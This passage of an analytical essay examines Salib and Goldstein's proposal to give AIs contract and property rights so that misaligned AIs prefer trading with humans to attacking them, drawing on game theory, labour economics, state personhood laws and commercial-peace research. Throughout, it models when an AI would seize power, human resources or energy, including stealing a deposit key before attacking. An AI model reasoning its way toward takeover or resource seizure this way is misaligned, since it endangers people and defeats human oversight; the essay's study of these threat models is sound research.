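A successful attacker might well keep much of what it had. Salib and Goldstein themselves write that it gains control of "everything that survives the conflict", which would include whatever remained of its own earnings.

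Humans could try to make more of an AI's wealth depend on peace. They might rent it computing power month by month instead of selling it the machines, or pay part of its wages as a pension. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies a related way to restore cooperation when the number of rounds is fixed, in which players put down refundable deposits. In the three-round example, a player that keeps its earnings gains 6 by attacking in the last round, so the threat of losing a deposit of more than 6 would deter it.

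For an ordinary contract, a bank or court could hold the deposit. An AI that defeated humans could take such a deposit back, so the AI's deposit would have to be something that its victory would destroy or put out of reach. One possibility is the encryption key to data the AI needed, if the only people who knew the key could erase it. The AI would then have a reason to copy the data or steal the key before attacking.

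Not knowing exactly when trade will end doesn't by itself solve the problem. Suppose both sides know that from 2060 trade will have a 30% chance of ending each year. If they trade daily, that risk is enough to make attacking the better choice from then on. Each side therefore has reason to strike in 2059, and the same reasoning then applies to earlier years. Peace can last only if neither side is confident that the risk will ever become that high.

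Filan illustrated this reasoning with a view he attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do it today. Salib replied that the two countries never fought an all-out nuclear war.

If a foreseeable end to trade leads to conflict, humans may not want to find out how long trade with AIs will remain profitable. Filan joked that it might be better not to look, or at least not to tell the AIs. Salib accepted that ignorance could help to keep the peace, but on balance preferred to know more, because humans could then use law to steer towards futures in which trade continued. For instance, humans might grant AIs rights on condition that they accepted limits on the speed of AI progress. Hiding the forecast also seems unlikely to work for long against AIs that can do their own economic forecasting.

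### What the folk theorem adds

Even without a known last round, repetition allows many outcomes besides peace. Game theorists call the main result the folk theorem, because it circulated among them before anyone published a proof. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) gives a standard version. Players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than a certain minimum if three conditions hold:

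- They care enough about future rounds.
- They can see what the others have done.
- They can punish anyone who breaks the agreed pattern.

A player's minimum is the best it can do when all the others are trying to hold its payoff down.

Courts can help with the second and third conditions when the dispute is about a contract. When there are many players, each may see only its own dealings. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) examines which networks of connections between players allow the theorem to hold in that case. In an economy of millions of humans and AIs, courts and public records could supply some of the missing connections.

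The folk theorem can't show that patient players will refrain from attacking, because a successful attack leaves nobody to punish the attacker. Whether they attack depends on how the value of future trade compares with what they would gain by attacking.

The theorem also covers very unequal bargains. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the two sides equally share a total gain of 6 from each round of trade. If an AI bargained its share up to 5, humans would gain only 1. With daily trade, the AI's yearly gains would then be 36.5% of the prize and humans' would be 7.3%. The AI would have more reason to keep the peace, but humans would prefer to attack if their discount rate and the yearly chance of an end added up to more than 7.3%. An AI that wanted peace would therefore do well to leave humans a large enough share.

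Some versions of the theorem allow for players who are certain to be replaced. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) discusses games with overlapping generations, in which newcomers replace players who leave after a limited time. Cooperation can survive if the players are patient and stay in the game long enough. Younger players can reward an older one in its final rounds for having behaved well, without asking for anything in return.

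A pension for retired AIs would work in a similar way, but it would have to deter an attack until the AI's final day. Near the end, the few remaining payments would be worth less than what the AI could gain by attacking. A pension without an end date would avoid this problem, and so might a final payment to something the AI cared about that would outlast it, such as a fund for research on prime numbers. Younger AIs that expected to keep trading with humans would also have a reason to stop a retiring AI from attacking, provided they were strong enough and didn't share its goals.

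## What humans could keep selling to AI systems

If both sides can foresee an end to profitable trade, each has a reason to attack before then. Contract rights can therefore keep the peace for long only if humans still have something AIs want to buy. Humans can sell their work and the resources they own, such as land, power stations and computer chips.

### Selling resources and selling work

Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI could gain from buying resources even if human work were worthless to it. Suppose humans own 1,000 chips, each worth 2 to them and 5 to an AI. Selling them all creates a total gain of 3,000, however long the sales take. After that, humans have only their work left to sell.

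Humans could make the trade last longer by renting out the chips. But an AI strong enough to seize the chips could stop paying rent, and if it attacked, it would keep whatever chips survived the war. It couldn't capture human work so easily, because dead people can't work and forced workers need guarding. An AI that relies on human work therefore has a reason to keep people alive, while one that wants only their property does not, so the long-run case for contract rights depends on work.

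### Jobs that humans still do better

Someone has an absolute advantage in a job if they can do it at a lower cost than others. Salib and Goldstein observe that humans still have this advantage in much physical work, such as folding laundry, but lost it long ago in chess and other tasks that a computer can fully simulate. They expect AIs to overtake humans at everything eventually, though this might take a long time because training data is hard to get in some fields, robots may remain clumsier than humans at delicate work, and current AIs fail at some surprisingly easy tasks. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer humans to do certain jobs.

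The human lead in digital work is shrinking fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients paid for at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. The top success rate rose more than 16-fold in about a year, though the best agent still fails on most projects.

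The index covers work that a freelancer can deliver online, so it shows little about plumbing or nursing. In economic models, the two kinds of work can fare differently. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations grow faster than they would have without it.

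Even a score of 100% on the index would not show that humans had nothing to sell. The index compares finished projects, but an AI's reasons for hiring people also depend on what else its computing power could have produced in the meantime, which the index doesn't measure.

### Why a better worker may hire a worse one

Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and would charge $300. Alice could do it in half an hour, so she has the absolute advantage. But she would give up $500 in fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Betty has the comparative advantage, meaning she gives up less than Alice would by preparing the return.

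The economist Noah Smith applied this idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but it produces more value as an engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, they produce $2,200 between them.

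In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that seeks prime numbers could gain from hiring people even if it were better than them at every job. Any computing power it uses to steer robots around its server room is unavailable for finding primes. It might therefore give humans something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula, in exchange for maintaining the servers. This trade wouldn't necessarily end if the AI became more intelligent, because there are infinitely many primes and it would always have a better use for its computing power than maintenance.

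Alice hires Betty because her time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of the chips or energy that the copies need. Salib and Goldstein conclude that comparative advantage can sustain trade for as long as two conditions hold:

- The AI is short of something that humans use little of.
- Diverting some of it to other jobs is costly for the AI.

Chips could meet both conditions, because people don't need them to survive. Energy doesn't meet the first, because people need food, heat and light. Suppose an AI would use computing power worth 200 to it if it made a repair itself. It could instead hire a human, but it would then have to provide the energy and land that keep the human alive.

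| What the AI is short of | Computing power saved by hiring | What the human's energy and land would have yielded | AI's gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Energy and land | 200 | 300 | −100 |

In the first row, any wage that costs the AI between 50 and 200 keeps the human alive and leaves the AI no worse off. No such wage exists in the second row, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in that position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

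Smith gives some evidence that chips currently limit computing power more than energy does. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), while energy prices have changed little over the long run, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. But Smith accepts that if more energy were enough to produce more computing power, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AIs. Smith reposted the essay in 2026 and said it could be read as a case for legal limits on data centres, so that they never take too much of the energy and land people need.

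### What happens as computing power becomes abundant

Advanced AI still needs scarce hardware. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they used leading models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. For comparison, the world has more than three billion workers, though an agent can work around the clock.

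However, Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the repair became cheaper for the AI at that rate, after a year hiring a human would save it only about 15 instead of 200. A human whose upkeep cost 50 would no longer be worth hiring.

Smith replies that abundant AI also makes society richer. People then spend more on whatever AI does best, so the value lost by diverting it to other work grows without limit. In the repair example, the human would keep the job if the value of computing power rose as quickly as the amount needed for the repair fell.

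The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that it would always keep up. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which a finite amount of computing power can do any job and the supply of computing power grows without limit. People still earn wages, because each job they do frees computing power for something else. But nobody earns more than the value of the computing power that could replace them. If replacing a worker for an hour takes 1,000 units of computing power worth 2 cents each, the worker can earn at most $20 an hour.

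In the basic model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Smith's prediction fits better with a second version, in which AIs also do scientific research. Technology then keeps making each unit of computing power more productive, and Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise too. But in both versions, wages shrink towards zero as a share of total income. Restrepo's figures imply that the brains of about eight billion people together still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the world's machines, but that the machines could eventually have at least 10²⁶ times as much as the brains.

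This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's early nineteenth-century theory of trade between countries, which might suggest that humans and AIs should each specialise. But the theory allows a very large country to gain from trade while still producing both goods. If AIs were relatively better at making bread and humans at making wine, AIs would make ever more bread as computing power grew, while a fixed number of humans could make only so much wine. Restrepo, in *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the same model, asks what good a world with abundant bread and no wine would be. Eventually it would be worth using some of the computing power to make wine too.

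Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. AIs eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside humans, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

Much of that work would give an AI no reason to stay at peace with humans, because the customers are other humans. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin's podcast discussion of Restrepo's paper, the economist Seth Benzell describes a Jewish ceremony in which a family pays five silver coins to a member of the priestly line after the birth of a firstborn son. A machine arguably can't replace the priest, but an AI that wants prime numbers gains nothing from the ceremony.

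The same problem limits another source of hope that Salib and Goldstein mention, the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their prices fall, and industries that improve more slowly can end up with a larger share of total spending. This is how agriculture and manufacturing shrank as a share of the American economy during the twentieth century. Human services could become a larger part of an economy with AGIs, at least until AIs could provide them cheaply. But this would help keep the peace only if AIs bought those services from humans.

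Trade might also end abruptly. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If the limit is instead what AIs know how to do, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of everyone whose work it automates. In a talk summarised in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes wages as probably rising until automation reaches some threshold and then collapsing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects comparative advantage to help only for a time. In an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he predicts that AI will eventually become too broadly effective and cheap for the argument to apply.

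### Whether people could live on their wages

Comparative advantage implies that humans have something to offer, but it doesn't set a minimum price. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* points out, it is compatible with mass displacement and a collapse in wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model of production to explain how wages could fall that far. Output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

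*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ. An AI that can do any job counts as an extra worker. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and AIs make the labour supply 100 times larger.

| What becomes 100 times larger | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour | 16% |
| Labour and capital | 63% |
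| Labour, capital and land | 100% |

Building more factories and railways would prevent much of the fall, but nobody can build more land. To keep wages in the second row from falling, technology would have to become about 58% more productive. Barnett thinks AI could bring at least that much progress, so wages might rise for many years. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

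Once progress slows, more AIs mean lower wages. In an economy without AIs, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AIs that needed less energy than people could keep working for less, so wages could stay below that level. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

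On the other hand, Restrepo argues that if AGI made workers as a group worse off, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and earn what they had earned before. But Restrepo accepts that this may fail if land or other resources are also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AIs for them. Benzell similarly objects that AIs might use up the wood before anyone in the zone could make a tool from it. Even so, Benzell gave about a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

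Hiring people also takes effort. Filan suggested to Salib that an AI's servers might be so intricate that explaining to a human how to clean them would take more effort than cleaning them. In the first row of the repair example, the AI gains 150 by hiring a human. If instructing and checking the human used computing power worth 160, the AI would lose 10 overall. Salib agreed that this effort could prevent trade, and that an oversupply of workers could push wages almost to zero.

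Low wages for humans would not by themselves give an AI a reason to attack, because the AI would keep more of the gains from trade and so have more to lose from a war. But humans would have less to lose, and people with no other income could not survive to keep trading.

### Trade compared with seizure

Ricardo's theory compares trading with not trading, but an AI that is strong enough could also attack humans and take their resources. Yudkowsky makes this objection in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replies to people who think superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room for everyone. Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Offering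 to work in return helps only if humans can use the sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could.

Yudkowsky illustrates Ricardo's theory with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

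Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, but it still saves an hour by trading 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. But if Sylvania's land would save it two hours, Freedonia would do better to take the land, unless the war took up more than an hour. Yudkowsky notes that Native Americans' work was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land, and that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once people had cars. Smith accepts the point about horses, whose stables took up valuable urban land.

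A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies the same reasoning to AIs. If AIs can replace people using fewer physical resources, the commenter argues, humans have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because the resources people use could support more AI labour instead.

Property rights change this calculation as long as AIs respect them. Suppose a human owns the energy and land that would yield 300 to the AI, and does the repair for a wage of 50. The AI saves computing power worth 200, so it gains 150 by hiring the human. The human needs the energy and land to live and won't sell them, so the AI can't get the 300 as well. But an AI considering an attack would compare the 150 with the 300. Even an AI that was sure to win would do better to keep the peace if war would destroy more than half of what it hoped to seize. Comparative advantage can therefore support Salib and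 Goldstein's argument, but where human property is worth more to an AI than human work, peace still depends on the losses and risks of war.

This complicates policies meant to protect people from falling wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Either could make up for lost wages, but if humans lived mainly on income from data centres they owned, an AI would have more to seize and no greater need for their work. Smith's limits on data centres would keep computing power scarce and human work valuable, but an AI that defeated humans could then build as many data centres as it liked.

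## Whether humans could keep their side of the bargain

An AI that works now in return for computing power later has to trust the humans who will decide whether to provide it. Contract rights protect the AI only while humans keep those rights in force. The peace Salib and Goldstein envision therefore depends on what an AI expects future legislatures, courts and companies to do, as well as on what humans can offer in trade.

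### Why a grant of rights is weaker than a contract

A court can make someone pay for breaking a contract, but if a legislature gives AIs the right to make contracts, no court can force the next legislature to keep that right. A new majority can repeal an ordinary statute, and it usually owes nothing to those who relied on it. Salib and Goldstein accept this, treating a grant of rights as binding in the short run but allowing humans to abandon it later. A constitutional amendment would be harder to reverse, but also much harder to pass.

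Peace can survive a higher risk of repeal when trade is worth more. Suppose a new legislature is elected every two years and has a 10% chance of repealing AIs' rights, or about 5% a year. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs and daily trade, an AI would still keep the peace if its discount rate were below about 17%. But if a year of trade were worth only 2.5% of the prize for attacking, the same risk would make attacking the better choice even for an AI that didn't discount the future at all.

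A repeal would rarely come as a surprise, because legislatures hold hearings and vote in public. This openness protects AIs against a hasty decision, but it also lets them see when the last round of trade is coming, which gives them a reason to attack before the vote. Humans could promise that a repeal would only stop new contracts and would let AIs keep the property they already had, but a later legislature could break that promise too.

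Even if the rights stayed in force, humans would write the laws and appoint the judges. Salib and Goldstein's model of a sale assumes a neutral court. Suppose instead that when a human seller takes an AI's money and delivers nothing, the court rules for the AI with probability *c*. The seller's expected payoff is then 5 − 3*c* from cheating and 3 from delivering, so delivering is more profitable only if *c* is above two-thirds. A court could be somewhat biased without doing much harm, but if it wrongly sided with humans in two out of five such cases, sellers would profit more by cheating AIs than by delivering.

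### Who gains from keeping the rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans will keep AIs' contract rights in place because they profit from them. However, the people who push for repeal may not be those who benefit from trade. Patients gain when an AI sells them a vaccine, but the AI's former owner would gain more by owning all of its output again. Salib and Goldstein describe contracts with weak AIs as sharing value that humans could have kept for themselves. They expect law to steer individuals towards what is best for humanity, but here the individuals would be lobbying to change the law.

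Humans could also keep the rights but make them less valuable, for example by taxing what AIs earn. An AI that earns 3 in each round does better by trading than by attacking if it expects more than 1,667 rounds. A tax of 1 per round would raise that threshold to 2,500. The way governments treat foreign companies suggests that a ruinous tax is unlikely but a moderate one is quite possible, and an AI would have to guess how high future governments would set it.

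### Law as a signal

Once lasting trade is worth more than a successful attack, the two sides are in a stag hunt, and each mainly needs to know what the other will do. Salib and Goldstein think law could help even if it didn't change anyone's payoffs. By granting rights, humans would show that they valued trade, understood the payoffs and intended to act on them. Each contract they honoured would add to the evidence. Salib and Goldstein compare this to nuclear arms agreements, in which rivals build trust by repeatedly sharing and checking information.

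Humans who planned to attack could also claim to be peaceful, so a signal of peace is convincing only if such humans would be unlikely to send it. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs rights early, while humans can still make them work for nothing. Humans would be giving up free labour that weak AIs had no power to withhold, and doing so before AIs could threaten anyone.

How much this would reassure an AI depends on what it thinks hostile humans would do. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will keep trading, and an 80% chance that humans who intend to keep trading would grant rights early.

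| How often humans who plan to attack later would grant rights early | AI's confidence in lasting trade after an early grant |
|---|---|
| 20% | 73% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 40% |

If trade is worth 6000, an AI does better by trading only if it is at least 50% sure that humans will keep their side of the bargain. With an early grant of contract rights, the AI would trade in the first row of the table but not in the other two.

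In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein allow that trading with weak AIs might be more profitable than forcing them to work. Humans would then lose nothing by granting rights early, but they think the grant would still reveal humans' true payoffs. This is only partly right. The grant would show that humans gain from trading with weak AIs, but humans who planned to attack as soon as AIs became dangerous would also gain from trading in the meantime, so they would be as willing to grant the rights as anyone else, as in the last row.

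### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein think humans should grant the rights before the first moderate-power AI appears. Since it will be hard to tell when that is about to happen, they would rather act too early than too late. They suggest that the best time may be as soon as AIs can reliably use the rights to their own benefit. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children may agree to foolish bargains, and current AIs sometimes agree to such bargains too. One customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

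The best objection Salib and Goldstein find to granting AIs rights early is that humans might be unable to undo it. Once AIs were trading and owning property throughout the economy, people might struggle to agree on taking their rights away. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would probably want to do this only after something frightening, such as a failed takeover attempt, and that the rights would then be unlikely to stop them, since people usually need reminding after a terrible crime that even the accused have rights. Salib and Goldstein also think overriding AI rights would matter less morally, because humans would have granted them to protect humans.

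If humans can cancel AIs' rights in an emergency, granting those rights early is safer for humans but less reassuring to AIs, because a peaceful AI could lose its rights over what another AI did. Suppose a year of trade is worth 2.5% of the prize for attacking, an AI's discount rate is 1.5%, and each year there is a 3% chance that some other AI attempts a takeover. If humans responded half the time by cancelling every AI's rights, the yearly chance of losing trade would be 1.5%. Added to the discount rate, this makes 3%, which is more than the 2.5% from trade, so the peaceful AI would do better to attack. If humans punished only the AIs that took part, it would do better to keep trading. Humans could therefore make the rights more credible by requiring evidence against each AI before cancelling its rights, though this would be difficult if thousands of copies shared the same goals.

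Salib and Goldstein's reply also works only if a frightening event occurs. An AI that slowly became rich and influential through lawful trade might never cause one. By the time people wanted to withdraw its rights, they might depend on it too heavily to do so.

### What law adds to reputation

Repeated dealing can reward honesty without a court. In Salib and Goldstein's sale, a seller who cheats gets 5 today instead of 3. If the buyer then refuses to deal with the seller again, the seller gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. A patient seller has no reason to cheat if the chance of dealing again after each round is at least a half. Even a court that ruled for the cheated buyer only a third of the time would lower the required chance to one in three.

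Reputation can also work among strangers if they share information. In the 2025 AXRP interview, Filan gave the example of credit ratings, and Salib added that banks must check their customers' identities and may blacklist suspected money launderers. These examples weaken Salib and Goldstein's contrast between Ellickson's close-knit neighbours, who can manage with informal norms, and a large economy that needs formal law. But an AI that could copy itself might escape a bad reputation by trading under a new name, unless someone kept track of which copy was which.

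Filan estimated that informal arrangements in his own life, such as a friend's promise to come to an event, work about 80% of the time. He suggested that a large business needs far more reliability. If a project needs ten suppliers, all ten will deliver only about 11% of the time if each is 80% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99% reliable. But Salib thought that an economy with a thousand times as many courts and no reputations would also work badly.

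Even if an AI kept its money in a digital wallet, as Salib told Filan it might, a good reputation would not stop the AI's owner from taking the money.

### Promises without legal rights

An AI company could make promises to its AIs without waiting for legislation. It could offer a misaligned model computing power in return for admitting its goals, or promise to run it again once humans know how to do so safely. The company could break any such deal at will, so an AI would have reason to believe a promise only if keeping it would harm the company less than losing the trust of later AIs and the public.

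Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, which costs little, but it has made no general promise to keep running retired models, which would cost much more. Promises that cost little to keep are easier to believe, but they also offer less to an AI that wants to pursue its own goals. Anthropic's promises also don't bind governments or rival companies.

A company could make a larger promise enforceable by signing a contract to pay a human trustee, who would agree to spend the money on the AI's goals. If the company didn't pay, the trustee could sue, but the AI would still have no remedy if the trustee kept the money. This might work for a single reward, but it would be a poor basis for thousands of rounds of trade, because every payment would pass through someone who could take it.

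### What American states are signalling

Some American legislatures are moving in the opposite direction from Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AIs legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or do something related. Four states have passed such laws. These figures come from *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of *Denying Personhood to AI*, a May 2026 report by Heather Alexander, Austin Smith and Lucius Caviola.

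| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the purpose of interpreting state statutes |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals or the environment |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in state law |

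Alexander and Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes all four as bans. But Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed only a definition. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, also summarizes Tennessee's law as a definition. Under a definition like Tennessee's, an AI can't claim rights that a statute gives to every "person", but the legislature could still pass a separate law letting AIs make contracts.

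Some newer bills would rule out more of what Salib and Goldstein propose. AI Frontiers reports that recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin list things an AI may not do, including own property and hold corporate office. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that a Democratic legislator was introducing a similar bill in Kentucky, so support isn't confined to Republicans.

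These four laws change little for now, because AIs have no rights to lose. AI Frontiers expects them mainly to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative, something Salib and Goldstein already thought judges were unlikely to do. The laws also leave open whether an AI can run a company, which is a legal person, and so make contracts in the company's name.

The laws are weak evidence of what humans will do once AIs are powerful, because their sponsors were mostly thinking about other things. The sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Other sponsors have cited religious belief, the safety of children who use chatbots, and the fear that companies will blame their AIs for accidents. Many people with such concerns might still honour an AI's contracts if trade proved valuable. Suppose an AI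 is 40% sure that humans will eventually keep trading. It puts the chance of them passing a ban today at 90% if they will keep trading and 95% if they won't. Seeing a ban would lower its confidence only to about 39%.

The laws could do more harm by causing delay. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights before any reaches moderate power, and describe legal change as slow and laborious. Idaho and Utah would first have to repeal or amend their bans. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the state laws or bills has an expiry date, and suggests legislators could add a ten-year limit, or require a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI minds has changed. Even without these changes, a later legislature could repeal the bans, just as it could repeal AI rights.

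AI Frontiers would prefer narrower laws, such as bans on AIs voting or using bank accounts or the stock market. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is compatible with a voting ban, since they take no firm position on political rights, but not with a ban on bank accounts, because an AI that can't keep its earnings has little to lose by attacking. Legislators who worry about companies blaming their AIs could instead make the companies liable for accidents and decide on AIs' contract and property rights later.

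## What trade has done to war and violence

Humans have never traded for long with AIs that could fight back, so an AI has no direct evidence of how humans would treat such a partner. Salib and Goldstein look instead at how trade has affected violence among humans. In an abstract of their article, they write that contract rights would lead to peace with AIs "for the same reasons economic interdependence tends to promote peace" between states. Political scientists call this theory the commercial peace, and Montesquieu and Kant held versions of it in the eighteenth century.

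Salib and Goldstein support the claim that trade promotes peace with a study of Indian cities, an experiment on Israeli voters and two works on trade between states. They also cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This count gives weak and strong studies the same weight, and many of the studies used the same records of the same wars. Later research suggests that the effect depends on whom a country trades with as well as how much it trades.

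### How trade could prevent war

The simplest explanation is that war interrupts trade, so countries that trade a lot have more to lose by fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's model, contracts keep the peace in the same way.

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) argue in *Investing in the Peace* that the prospect of losing trade generally can't prevent disputes. They trace war to hidden information about each side's strength and resolve, which trade doesn't remove. If country A knows that country B is afraid of losing trade, A can demand more, but A still doesn't know how much B will accept.

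In their example, two states compete for $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A $20. It would cost B between nothing and $40, and only B knows the figure. Gartzke and colleagues don't calculate how trade changes the risk in this example, but it is easy to do if every cost in the range is equally likely and A makes a single offer:

| Who would lose $10 of trade in a war | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
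|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40 | 25% |
| Only B | $35 | 12.5% |
| Only A | $45 | 12.5% |
| Both | $40 | 0% |

When only B has trade to lose, A offers $5 less. B would always have accepted $40, so A's harder bargaining brings back half of the original risk of war. That is still less risk than before, and the risk disappears when both would lose trade. Gartzke and colleagues are right that a state can exploit its partner's dependence, but in this example the prospect of losing trade helps prevent war.

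Their own explanation is that trade and investment let states show how determined they are without using force. A government that suspends trade, or makes threats that frighten investors away, harms its own economy. A bluffing government would be less willing to do that, so its opponent learns something it could not learn from words alone.

A third explanation is that exporters, investors and workers in each country who profit from trade have a reason to lobby for peace. In research that Gartzke and colleagues review, Etel Solingen argues that domestic coalitions in favour of open markets can form ties across a region and make it more peaceful. Paul Papayoanou warns that the same interests can keep a country from standing up to an aggressive trading partner, because the partner can threaten to cut off trade.

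### Whether states that trade fight less

Most studies of the commercial peace compare pairs of states. For each pair and each year, researchers record whether the two had a militarised dispute, anything from a show of force to a full war. They then test whether pairs that traded more had fewer disputes, after allowing for factors like distance, alliances and military power.

*Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) uses data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. It reports that two states that both depended economically on their trade with each other were 43% less likely than a typical pair to have a dispute in any given year. More democracy lowered the risk by 33%, shared membership of many international organisations by 24%, and all three factors together by 71%. The effect of trade was particularly clear for disputes in which soldiers died.

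An effect of this size is much weaker than the result of Salib and Goldstein's model, in which lasting trade gives neither side any reason to attack. If two sides had a 1% chance of war each year, cutting that chance by 43% would lower the chance of war over 50 years from about 40% to about 25%. That would be a large benefit, but most people would still consider a 25% chance of war with AIs intolerable. Humans and AIs might also not share the democratic institutions and international organisations that add to the effect of trade between states.

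Barbieri reached the opposite conclusion in 1996. Using data from 1870 to 1938, she found that states that depended heavily on each other's trade had more disputes. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure dependence. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade with the partner as a share of national income. If two countries trade only with each other, but that trade is just 0.5% of each one's national income, they are completely dependent on each other by Barbieri's measure and almost independent by Oneal and Russett's. Their measure seems closer to what a country would lose in a war, and Gartzke and colleagues suspect that Barbieri's measure produced her result.

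The answer also depends on which pairs of states researchers include. Russett and Oneal's (1999) reply to Barbieri, *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, found no relationship between trade and peace among all pairs from 1950 to 1992, but a peaceful effect among "politically relevant" pairs, which are neighbours or include a major power. Most other pairs, such as Bolivia and Burundi, have little to trade and nothing to fight about, so trade can hardly make them more peaceful. Humans and AIs would have plenty to fight about, so the politically relevant pairs are the better comparison.

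A more serious problem is that disputes between pairs of countries are not independent. When Britain and France declared war on Germany in September 1939, they created two disputes in the data, but both arose from Germany's invasion of Poland. Treating such disputes as separate makes the evidence look stronger than it is. According to *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, most of the statistical power of trade and the related variables disappears once the analysis accounts for geography and for links between disputes.

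Investment may matter more than trade in goods. Gartzke and colleagues reanalysed data used by Oneal and Russett, adding measures of how closely countries' financial and monetary systems were connected. These measures were usually statistically significant, while the effects of trade and democracy became marginal or insignificant. This fits their theory about signals, because investors tend to react to a threat of war more quickly than importers do. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke went further and concluded that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states explain the peace usually credited to democracy.

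### Whether peace comes from trade or trade from peace

Companies avoid trading with countries they expect their own country to fight soon. Peaceful pairs of states would therefore trade more even if trade did nothing to keep them peaceful. But Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs the right to trade would reduce conflict only if trade causes peace.

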